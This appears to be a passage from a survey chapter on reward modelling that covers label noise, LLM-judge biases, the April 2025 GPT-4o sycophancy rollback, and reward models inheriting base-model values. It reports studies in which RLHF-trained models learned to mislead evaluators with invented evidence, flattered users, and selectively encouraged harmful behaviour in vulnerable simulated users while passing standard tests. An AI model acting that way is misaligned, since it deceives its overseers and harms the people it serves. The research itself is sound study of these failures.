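However, many disagreements are not errors. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted the disagreements in human-labeled datasets into ten categories. Most of the disagreements came from factors such as underspecified tasks and response style. If a prompt doesn't specify a length, for example, two careful annotators can reasonably choose different answers.

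### Judges told that they had chosen the other answer

In Wu's second experiment, fifteen language models each compared 200 pairs of answers and explained their choices. The next message calmly congratulated the model on choosing the answer it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six in 4.1 to 33 percent.

The model's first reply stayed in the conversation, which made the false claim easy to catch. When Wu limited that reply to a label with no reasons, four models accepted false claims significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models still rejected almost every false claim.

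Open pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, the user described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Among the thirteen models with valid data, the median rate of giving in was 91.4 percent. This sycophancy makes any pipeline risky if the judge can see which answer somebody favors. In the common arrangement where a judge labels each pair in a fresh prompt, with no hint of the expected verdict, this pressure is absent and the biases described later in this section matter more.

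Wu also reports that models accepted the false claim more often when their initial preference was weak. Wu classed a preference as weak if it contradicted the human label, so models accepted the claim more often where they had initially disagreed with the annotators. Such disagreement is only an indirect sign of uncertainty.

### Why accuracy barely moved

For the third experiment, Wu randomly flipped between 0 and 50 percent of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on the resulting data, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). Wu measured pairwise accuracy, which is the share of test pairs where the preferred answer gets the higher score, and the reward margin, which is the average difference between the two scores.

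The margin fell by half at 16.3 percent corruption for DeBERTa and 32.6 percent for Gemma, but accuracy barely changed. The table gives Wu's results for DeBERTa and a calculated column, which the next paragraph explains.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost (points) | Test pairs where the preferred answer changed | A true reward gap of 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% | 0.78 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% | 0.37 |
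| 50% | 17.4 | 44% | 0 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means that labelers choose the better answer 73.1 percent of the time. If 10 percent of the labels then flip at random, the recorded share is

0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.269 = 0.685.

A score gap of log(0.685 / 0.315) = 0.78 predicts a 68.5 percent preference for the better answer. That answer still scores higher as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can stay almost the same while the gap shrinks.

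In this idealized calculation, 25 percent corruption is enough to halve any gap, and large gaps halve with less. DeBERTa's figure is within that limit, but Gemma's is above it and so must partly reflect the training settings or the curve that Wu fitted to the margins.

A smaller margin does no harm by itself, because halving every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling β, the weight of the KL penalty, and developers can reverse it by lowering β. Changes in the ranking are harder to undo. At 10 percent corruption, DeBERTa reversed its ranking of 11.3 percent of the test pairs but lost only 0.9 points of accuracy. Judged by the test labels, about 6 pairs in 100 must have gone from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. Some of these changes would also appear between two training runs on clean data.

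Corruption also made the reward models rely more on length, a spurious feature. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at 30 percent corruption. At 50 percent corruption, where the labels contain no information about quality, DeBERTa still ranked answers partly by length, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

### Flips on close pairs

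Wu also flipped 30 percent of the labels in two targeted ways. Flipping the pairs with the largest reward margins left the signal largely intact, while flipping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it in both reward models. DeBERTa's preferred answer changed on 23 percent of test pairs in the first case and 40 percent in the second.

Wu's explanation is that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of what the reward model learns. The Bradley-Terry loss partly supports this, because a label the model already predicts produces only a small correction. Once the model separates a clear pair by 3 points, a correct label produces a correction of only 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a pair it scores equally. After the model has learned the obvious distinctions, most of the remaining corrections come from close pairs, and if their labels are reversed, the model learns the finer distinctions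 backward.

This explanation is incomplete. A reversed label on the clear pair would produce a correction of 0.95 in the wrong direction, so by the same reasoning, reversed labels on clear pairs should also do great damage. They may have done less because the differences in clear pairs also appear in many correctly labeled pairs, which outweigh the errors, but Wu's experiment doesn't test this.

People are also more likely to mislabel close pairs, so random flipping may understate the harm from the same number of real mistakes. But Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, whereas annotators who guess on close pairs get about half of them right. Guessing removes information without training the reward model to prefer the worse response.

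### What corruption did to best-of-n

Wu then used the corrupted reward models for best-of-n selection. A language model, Gemma-3n-E4B, wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest among the first n. The reward model trained on the original labels served as the reference. Selection with uncorrupted labels raised the reference score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased, and at 50 percent corruption, selection was effectively no better than picking an answer at random.

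Meanwhile, every reward model gave its chosen answers higher scores as n grew, including the one trained on 50 percent flipped labels. This happens however inaccurate the scores are, because the highest of 64 scores cannot be lower than the highest of the first 32. A developer who watches only the proxy reward would see steady improvement even if the answers were not getting better.

Aouad and colleagues measured gains from more data with a third of the labels flipped. The result at 50 percent is consistent with those gains, because random flips leave some information in the labels at any rate below 50 percent. Wu did not train a policy, and the reference was itself a reward model trained on noisy labels.

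### Random noise

Whether more labels can fix an error depends on its source, and random mistakes are the easiest to fix. If annotators independently choose the better answer 75 percent of the time, a majority vote is right 84 percent of the time with three annotators and 90 percent with five. Labeling more pairs also helps, because the reward model averages over similar comparisons.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model with unlimited data ranks answers correctly if each judgment reflects an answer's average value plus random noise. The noise must be independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and that distribution must be an ordinary one such as the normal. Developers can build a known error rate into the Bradley-Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues did.

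### Disagreement merged into one score

More labels do not help when annotators want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. In their hypothetical example, users of a chatbot for college applicants rate whether it should mention the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. If 80 percent of users have high incomes and would rather see something else, most labels go against mentioning the grant.

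Suppose mentioning the grant makes an answer worth 1 unit less to each high-income user and 20 units more to each low-income user. On average, users gain 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units from the mention. But the reward model learns a gap of log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 in favor of leaving the grant out, because comparisons record which answer each person prefers, not how much it matters to them.

With more than two answers, the reward model's ranking can also differ from a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data and that annotators compare all pairs equally often. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but the reward model ranks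 B first because B's Borda count is 0.7 and A's is 0.6.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B. Without C in the comparisons, A would get the highest reward. The reward for an answer therefore depends partly on which other answers the developers happened to include.

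Annotators can exploit this. If the 60 percent who favor A still rank it first but falsely rank C above B, B's average falls to 40 percent, C's rises to 50 percent, and A wins with 60 percent.

The instructions given to annotators can be hidden context too. In HH-RLHF, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness data, one on the harmlessness data, and one on both. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4 percent of the prompts, compared with 3.7 percent for the harmlessness model and 25.1 percent for the combined model.

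Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of one number. A wide range indicates that hidden context probably influenced the labels. Developers can then score answers by the low end of the range, which penalizes answers that are good by one standard and terrible by another. With the better of two versions, scoring by the lowest 1 percent of the range cut the jailbreak figure from 32.1 to 13.4 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2 percent. Scoring by the average was no better than using an ordinary reward model, so the benefit came from using the low end. The researchers tested only reward models, not policies trained on the new scores.

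The method shows that people disagree, but someone still has to decide whose preference should prevail. Scoring by the low end of the range is one such decision, because it gives any group with a strong objection a near-veto.

### Systematic errors learned as values

Some errors push most labels in the same direction, as when annotators reward confident writing that they have no time to check. More labels then only reinforce the reward model's mistake. In an early case from 2017, human evaluators rewarded a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) later measured the effect in language models with about 7 billion parameters.

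In one task, the model answered questions about long passages, and in the other it wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to judge a program, and they could write and run their own tests on the programs. For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried one reward model trained on general chat preferences and another trained on human judgments of this kind of answer. For the programs, they had too few human judgments, so they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

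| | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved, before RLHF | Wrong answers approved, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward was the cause.

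Polling more evaluators would not have helped. If each evaluator independently approves a wrong answer 65 percent of the time, a majority vote of three approves it 72 percent of the time. More time, better tools or a way to check the answer might help, because they let the evaluator see more. The tight limits were part of Wen's design, so the figures do not apply to experts working without a deadline. Quick ratings from users, such as the thumbs-up data in the next section, involve even less checking.

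### The UltraFeedback scoring error

Ordinary software faults can also cause errors in AI labels. *UltraFeedback* is a dataset with over a million pieces of GPT-4 feedback on 250,000 conversations. GPT-4 scored each answer for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a critique with a separate overall score. Developers used the overall scores to choose the preferred answers for training Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model.

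In late 2023, Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling software, sorted the preferred answers by score and read some of those at the top. Many were bad answers with highly negative written critiques but a recorded score of 10, the maximum. The staff found hundreds of such cases, reported the bug and narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples.

While the repair was under way, Argilla stopped using the overall score and averaged the four separate ratings instead. The preferred answer then changed in about half of the cases. Most of these changes must have come from the switch to averaging. Wu attributes them to the scoring bug, but 2,000 faulty examples cannot account for half of such a large dataset. Choosing a formula is also a value judgment, as *Helpful or Safe?* argues, because when the most helpful answer is not the safest, a single label has to favor one or the other.

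Argilla trained a new model, Notus, with Zephyr's recipe and the new labels. Notus won 91.4 percent of comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark, compared with 90.6 percent for Zephyr, and scored 7.30 on the MT-Bench benchmark, compared with 7.34. Replacing half of the preferred answers had almost no measurable effect. Many of the replaced answers may have been about as good as the new ones, or the benchmarks, which also rely on LLM judges, may have missed the difference. Argilla found the bug by reading examples, not from the benchmark scores.

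### Position bias

LLM judges often favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. If one summary in each pair is better, a reversed verdict must be wrong in one of the two orders, so a judge with a 53 percent reversal rate that sees each pair once in random order gets at least 26 percent of them wrong.

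The favored position was usually the one next to the article, so it changed when the researchers moved the article from the beginning of the prompt to the end. The summaries were nearly equal in length and similar in content. Zarei and colleagues suggest that position decides the verdict when the judge finds little difference in quality. If so, reversals would be less common on pairs where one summary is clearly better.

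The bias also varies between models. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second answer, GPT-4o-mini favored it moderately, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash hardly favored it at all.

If the new policy's answer always comes second, a judge that favors the second position will systematically overrate it. Developers can turn this position bias into random noise by shuffling the order. Zarei and colleagues also let judges declare a tie and had them assess each criterion before choosing. These changes reduced the disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 percent. The researchers measured consistency, not agreement with people, so a judge could make the same choice in both orders and still prefer the wrong summary.

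Shuffling does not correct the bias toward longer summaries. The longer summary won 74 percent of the decided comparisons before Zarei and colleagues equalized the lengths, and the slightly longer one still won 57 percent afterward.

### Self-preference and preference leakage

If LLM judges favor their own writing, they will pass that preference on to every model trained on their labels. Measurements of this bias vary widely. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings and found differences from −38 to +90 percent on the Arena-Hard benchmark, so some judges rated their own answers lower than other judges did.

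Much of the apparent self-preference may come from judges' lack of ability, since a model that answers a question wrongly is also likely to misjudge other answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. If the judge is just as likely to vote for the replacement, self-preference cannot be the reason. In their reproductions of four earlier studies, lack of ability accounted for 89.6 percent of the measured bias on average, and about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant after correcting for it.

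The remaining bias was larger in more capable judges. Among Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, it was about zero or slightly negative in models with up to 3 billion parameters, 4.9 points at 7 billion and 11.9 points at 32 billion. Large models do much of the labeling, so the low average is not very reassuring.

Telling an AI judge who wrote a response can itself bias its scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints, which had no writing style that could reveal their source. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made each selection. The judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Removing names from the prompt is an easy precaution against this bias.

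A judge can also favor models trained on its output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same small model on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had those three large models judge the copies against one another. Their leakage score compares two judges, each with a "student" trained on its answers. It measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student 60 percent of the wins and Gemini gives the same student 40 percent, the average is 50 percent, and GPT-4o's rate is 20 percent above it. The final score averages this excess across the two judges' students.

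With a 14-billion-parameter student, the leakage score was 27.9 percent for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 21.9 percent for Llama and Gemini, and 1.7 percent for GPT-4o and Llama. Leakage increased with the share of training data that came from the judge. It matters most when a developer uses the same model to write the training answers and evaluate the result, because the evaluation then rewards imitating that model's habits.

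The answers in these measurements were not written to deceive the judges. A later section covers policies that learn to exploit their judge during training.

### The case for AI labels

Despite these problems, AI labels are cheap enough that developers can afford far more of them than human labels. As of 2026, Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at $1 to more than $10 and an AI label at less than one cent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a lower human cost, $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, for a project with fewer than 20 trained annotators.

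Banerjee and colleagues compared human-labeled and synthetic preference pairs at equal cost. They estimated that a human-labeled pair costs $1.30 and a synthetic pair costs one to two cents, including generating the answers. For helpfulness, $1,000 buys 769 human-labeled pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data, first by imitating the preferred answers and then with DPO.

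At every shared budget from $100 to $1,000, the synthetic data did at least as well as the human data. On helpfulness, most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models overtook the best synthetic result, but on summaries, human data never caught up. Splitting the budget between the two did no better than using the better source alone.

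The judge that evaluated these models agreed with the two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. On helpfulness, it agreed with one annotator on 72 percent of comparisons and with the other on 76 percent, while the annotators agreed with each other on 80 percent. On summaries, it agreed with them on 78 and 66 percent, and they agreed with each other on 60 percent. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) cites earlier work that put agreement between GPT-4o and people at about 80 percent for text.

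The budget comparison is weaker evidence about the labels themselves, because the synthetic pairs also contained different answers, written by a newer model than those in some of the human datasets. Imitating better answers improves a policy even if the preference labels add little. The results were also scored by an LLM judge, and it could favor models trained on AI-written text. Banerjee and colleagues reduced the risk of preference leakage by using different models to write answers, label them and evaluate the trained policies.

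More data doesn't guarantee a better reward model. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial data brought almost no improvement, but adding curated pairs improved the model. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, a couple of percent of the final data, and their work guided the automatic selection of the rest.

AI ratings can also show where human effort is most useful. *Same Words, Different Judgments* reports that people agreed with each other more when AI ratings clearly separated two answers. Developers could let AI judges label the clear pairs and pay several people to label each close pair, where a single human label is least reliable.

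## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

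OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, says that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The system prompt may have contributed. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) reports a hacker's claim that the original prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe" and that the revised one told it to avoid sycophantic flattery. But OpenAI later replaced the whole model, and its own explanation is about training.

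### Adding a reward to a weighted sum

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written principles, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

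OpenAI has not published its formula or weights. The simplest way to combine two rewards is a weighted sum, r = r₁ + w · r₂, where r₁ is the primary reward, r₂ is predicted user approval and w is the weight on approval. The table shows invented scores for two replies to the cereal café question.

| | Primary reward | Approval | Total, w = 0 | Total, w = 0.2 | Total, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
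| Honest reply | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.05 |

The primary reward is 0.2 higher for the honest reply, and approval is 0.6 higher for the flattering one, so the flattering reply has the higher total reward once w exceeds one third. The primary reward still ranks the replies correctly, but weighted approval outweighs it. Suppose the starting model writes both replies equally often and β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.1. The optimal policy then produces the honest reply 7.4 times as often as the flattering one at w = 0 and 2.2 times as often at w = 0.2. At w = 0.5, it produces the flattering reply 2.7 times as often as the honest one.

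The same arithmetic shows how changes that pass separate tests can cause a failure when combined. At w = 0.2, the approval term cuts the honest reply's lead from 0.20 to 0.08. A second change that reduces that lead by another 0.12 would also look harmless alone, but the two together would put the flattering reply ahead by 0.04. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and each of the April changes had looked beneficial on its own.

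A signal with a small weight can still have a large influence. If approval scores ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, a weight of 0.05 would have the same effect as 0.5 does here. Developers therefore need to check how widely a new signal's scores vary among answers to the same prompt.

Meta has published the reward weights from a similar experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. To these they added a reward model that predicted whether a user would mark a reply with a heart, called a Love reaction. Each reward applied to its own set of prompts, so the rewards were not summed for each answer, but more influence on the policy for one meant less for the others.

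| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. At the higher weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished. Lowering the weight to 0.1 stopped the repeated goodbyes but still made the model somewhat less helpful. Hearts were also rare, at about one per thousand messages, so the 28 percent increase amounts to roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

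### Why the tests passed

Before the launch, the GPT-4o update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. None of the evaluations used for launch decisions measured sycophancy, although the company's principles explicitly discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. Users rated the winning version, known internally as HH, more highly and came back more often each day, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

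The A/B test could not detect the problem because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people give too many thumbs up to flattery, training on those ratings produces more flattery, and the test records that as an improvement. A reward and a live test can be closely related, as Han and colleagues found at Meta. Across ten earlier model versions, their reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests. They recommend checking the score before release, alongside tests of other qualities. But for a policy trained on that score, a successful A/B test on the same reactions adds little independent evidence that the answers are good.

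By OpenAI's account, some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand said that this one "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the update because the user data were positive. The company later called this the wrong decision.

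After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight. Return rates would be a poor measure of it, since HH did well on daily returns. At Meta, users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active in their second week. A test for sycophancy needs a standard that does not depend on pleasing the user, such as a set of false claims that the model should correct.

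### The evidence from 2023

Researchers had documented this bias well before the update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 labeled pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected the labelers' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer labelers preferred. The effect was modest, since no feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Labelers also favored truthful answers.

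Sharma and colleagues then tested the preference model, or reward model, that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The preference model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These figures are for unusually persuasive flattery, because the researchers had used a preference model to select each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts.

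Optimizing against the Claude 2 preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. With best-of-n sampling, the assistant gave in less often to a user's wrong suggestions. During reinforcement learning, it increasingly tailored its feedback to the user's tastes and repeated the user's mistakes. The assistant was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so the preference model could not have been the only cause.

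Thumbs-up data may be more biased than crowdworkers' labels because the person rating the answer also wrote the prompt. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture but do not test that this makes rewards favor sycophancy more, since a user who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that affirms it.

They worked out how training amplifies such a bias. Agreement with false claims increases exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than correcting ones. Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 20 percent of the time and every agreeing answer scores 0.1 higher than every correction. At β = 0.1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 2.7, and the optimal policy agrees 40 percent of the time. The agreement rate rises much less if the starting model almost never agrees.

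Shapira and colleagues measured how common this bias is in public reward models by scoring 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for every answer that agrees with a false claim. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 returns agreement to 20 percent. The formula gives the smallest change to the trained policy that keeps training from amplifying sycophancy, but it leaves the starting model's sycophancy in place. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy trained against a detector can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the full method in training.

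### Measurements from 2026

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people preferred more agreeable answers in three human preference datasets. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, so the paper also checked whether each user's claim deserved agreement, and found that much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

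For false moral or interpersonal claims, however, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators from five countries to study diverse values. This fits the conjecture about users who rate answers to their own prompts, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it. The results do show that the preference for flattery in human labels varies between datasets.

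Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) challenge the preference-data explanation more strongly in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three families of open models after every stage of training. One of their benchmarks, SycEval, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects.

| Answers abandoned (SycEval) | Initial training | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Final model |
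|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Across three benchmarks and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after instruction tuning. Human preferences may still have contributed indirectly, because developers often use answers from existing models for instruction tuning, and those models may have had preference training. The absolute rates may also depend on how the prompts were worded. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, cites work in which phrasing the user's input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed measured sycophancy.

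These results are compatible with OpenAI's account, in which the new signal strengthened a tendency the model already had. The version OpenAI restored in April 2025 was also too sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

Personal information about the user can make sycophancy worse after training. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. OpenAI had also found that ChatGPT's memory feature worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

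Anthropic reports that sycophancy "markedly improved" from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which are the opposite fault.

### Whether better testing is enough

OpenAI treated the incident as a correctable failure of its review process. The company promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a launch over behavior problems even when the A/B results looked good. Those rules would probably have stopped the April update, since testers had noticed a problem and the flattery was easy to see.

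Critics doubted that better checks would be enough. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford group on trustworthy AI, told Goldman that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how developers train models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that training against sycophancy might instead teach a model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

An earlier experiment supports Adler's concern. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In therapy-style conversations, some users whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior. Even when only 2 percent of users were like this, the model learned to encourage their harmful behavior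 while giving the others appropriate advice. The trained models often scored little or no worse than before on standard sycophancy tests.

Using an LLM judge to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment shows what training on such ratings can produce but doesn't measure how often real users give them.

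Replacing users with AI judges does not necessarily remove the pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked out values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. They trained a small Llama model on rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed those values. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher with the rubrics that emphasized them.

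OpenAI's later models show that developers can reduce flattery, but also that some users want it. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, about 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users still used it every day. Fortune (2026) estimates that this could be about 100,000 people. Some of them protested because they preferred GPT-4o's personality to that of GPT-5.2.

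## Reward models that inherit values from their base model

A reward model starts as a pretrained language model, and what it learned in pretraining can affect its scores. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models built for the same purpose rank the same answers very differently. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, traced one of these differences to the language models that the reward models were built from.

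### Scoring every one-word answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, word fragments or other short strings. Its vocabulary is finite, so researchers can test every possible one-token answer to a question. Christian and colleagues call this exhaustive token search. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward for each token as the answer. This required about 256,000 scores for a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for one built on Meta's Llama 3. The search always finds the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens, which can be missed when answers are sampled from a language model.

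The researchers applied the search to ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, chosen from the upper ranks of RewardBench. One developer had trained two of them on the same preference data, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "love" highest, and the Llama-based model scored variants of "freedom" highest.

The Llama-based model scored "freedom" only slightly higher than "LOVE", at 3.36 compared with 3.25. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means labelers would choose "freedom" over "LOVE" 53 percent of the time. The Gemma-based model's 20 highest-scoring tokens did not include "freedom".

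The two rankings differed even more at the bottom. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Both models had learned from the same labels, so the labels alone cannot explain the difference.

### How much the base model explains

To test whether this pattern was general, Christian and colleagues measured how closely the token rankings agreed for all 45 pairs of reward models. They then tested which facts about a pair predicted its agreement. Whether the two models shared a base model explained 27 percent of the variance in agreement.

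The 27 percent figure comes from considering the base model alone. When the researchers also included developer, size and RewardBench rank, most of the base model's contribution disappeared, and similarity in RewardBench rank predicted agreement best. These factors are hard to separate in a sample of ten. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and ranked in the top five, while all six Llama-based models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and ranked between 10th and 20th. The figure therefore partly reflects size and rank. The controlled training runs in the 2026 paper are the best evidence of the base model's influence, followed by the pair of models from one developer.

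### Low scores for identity groups

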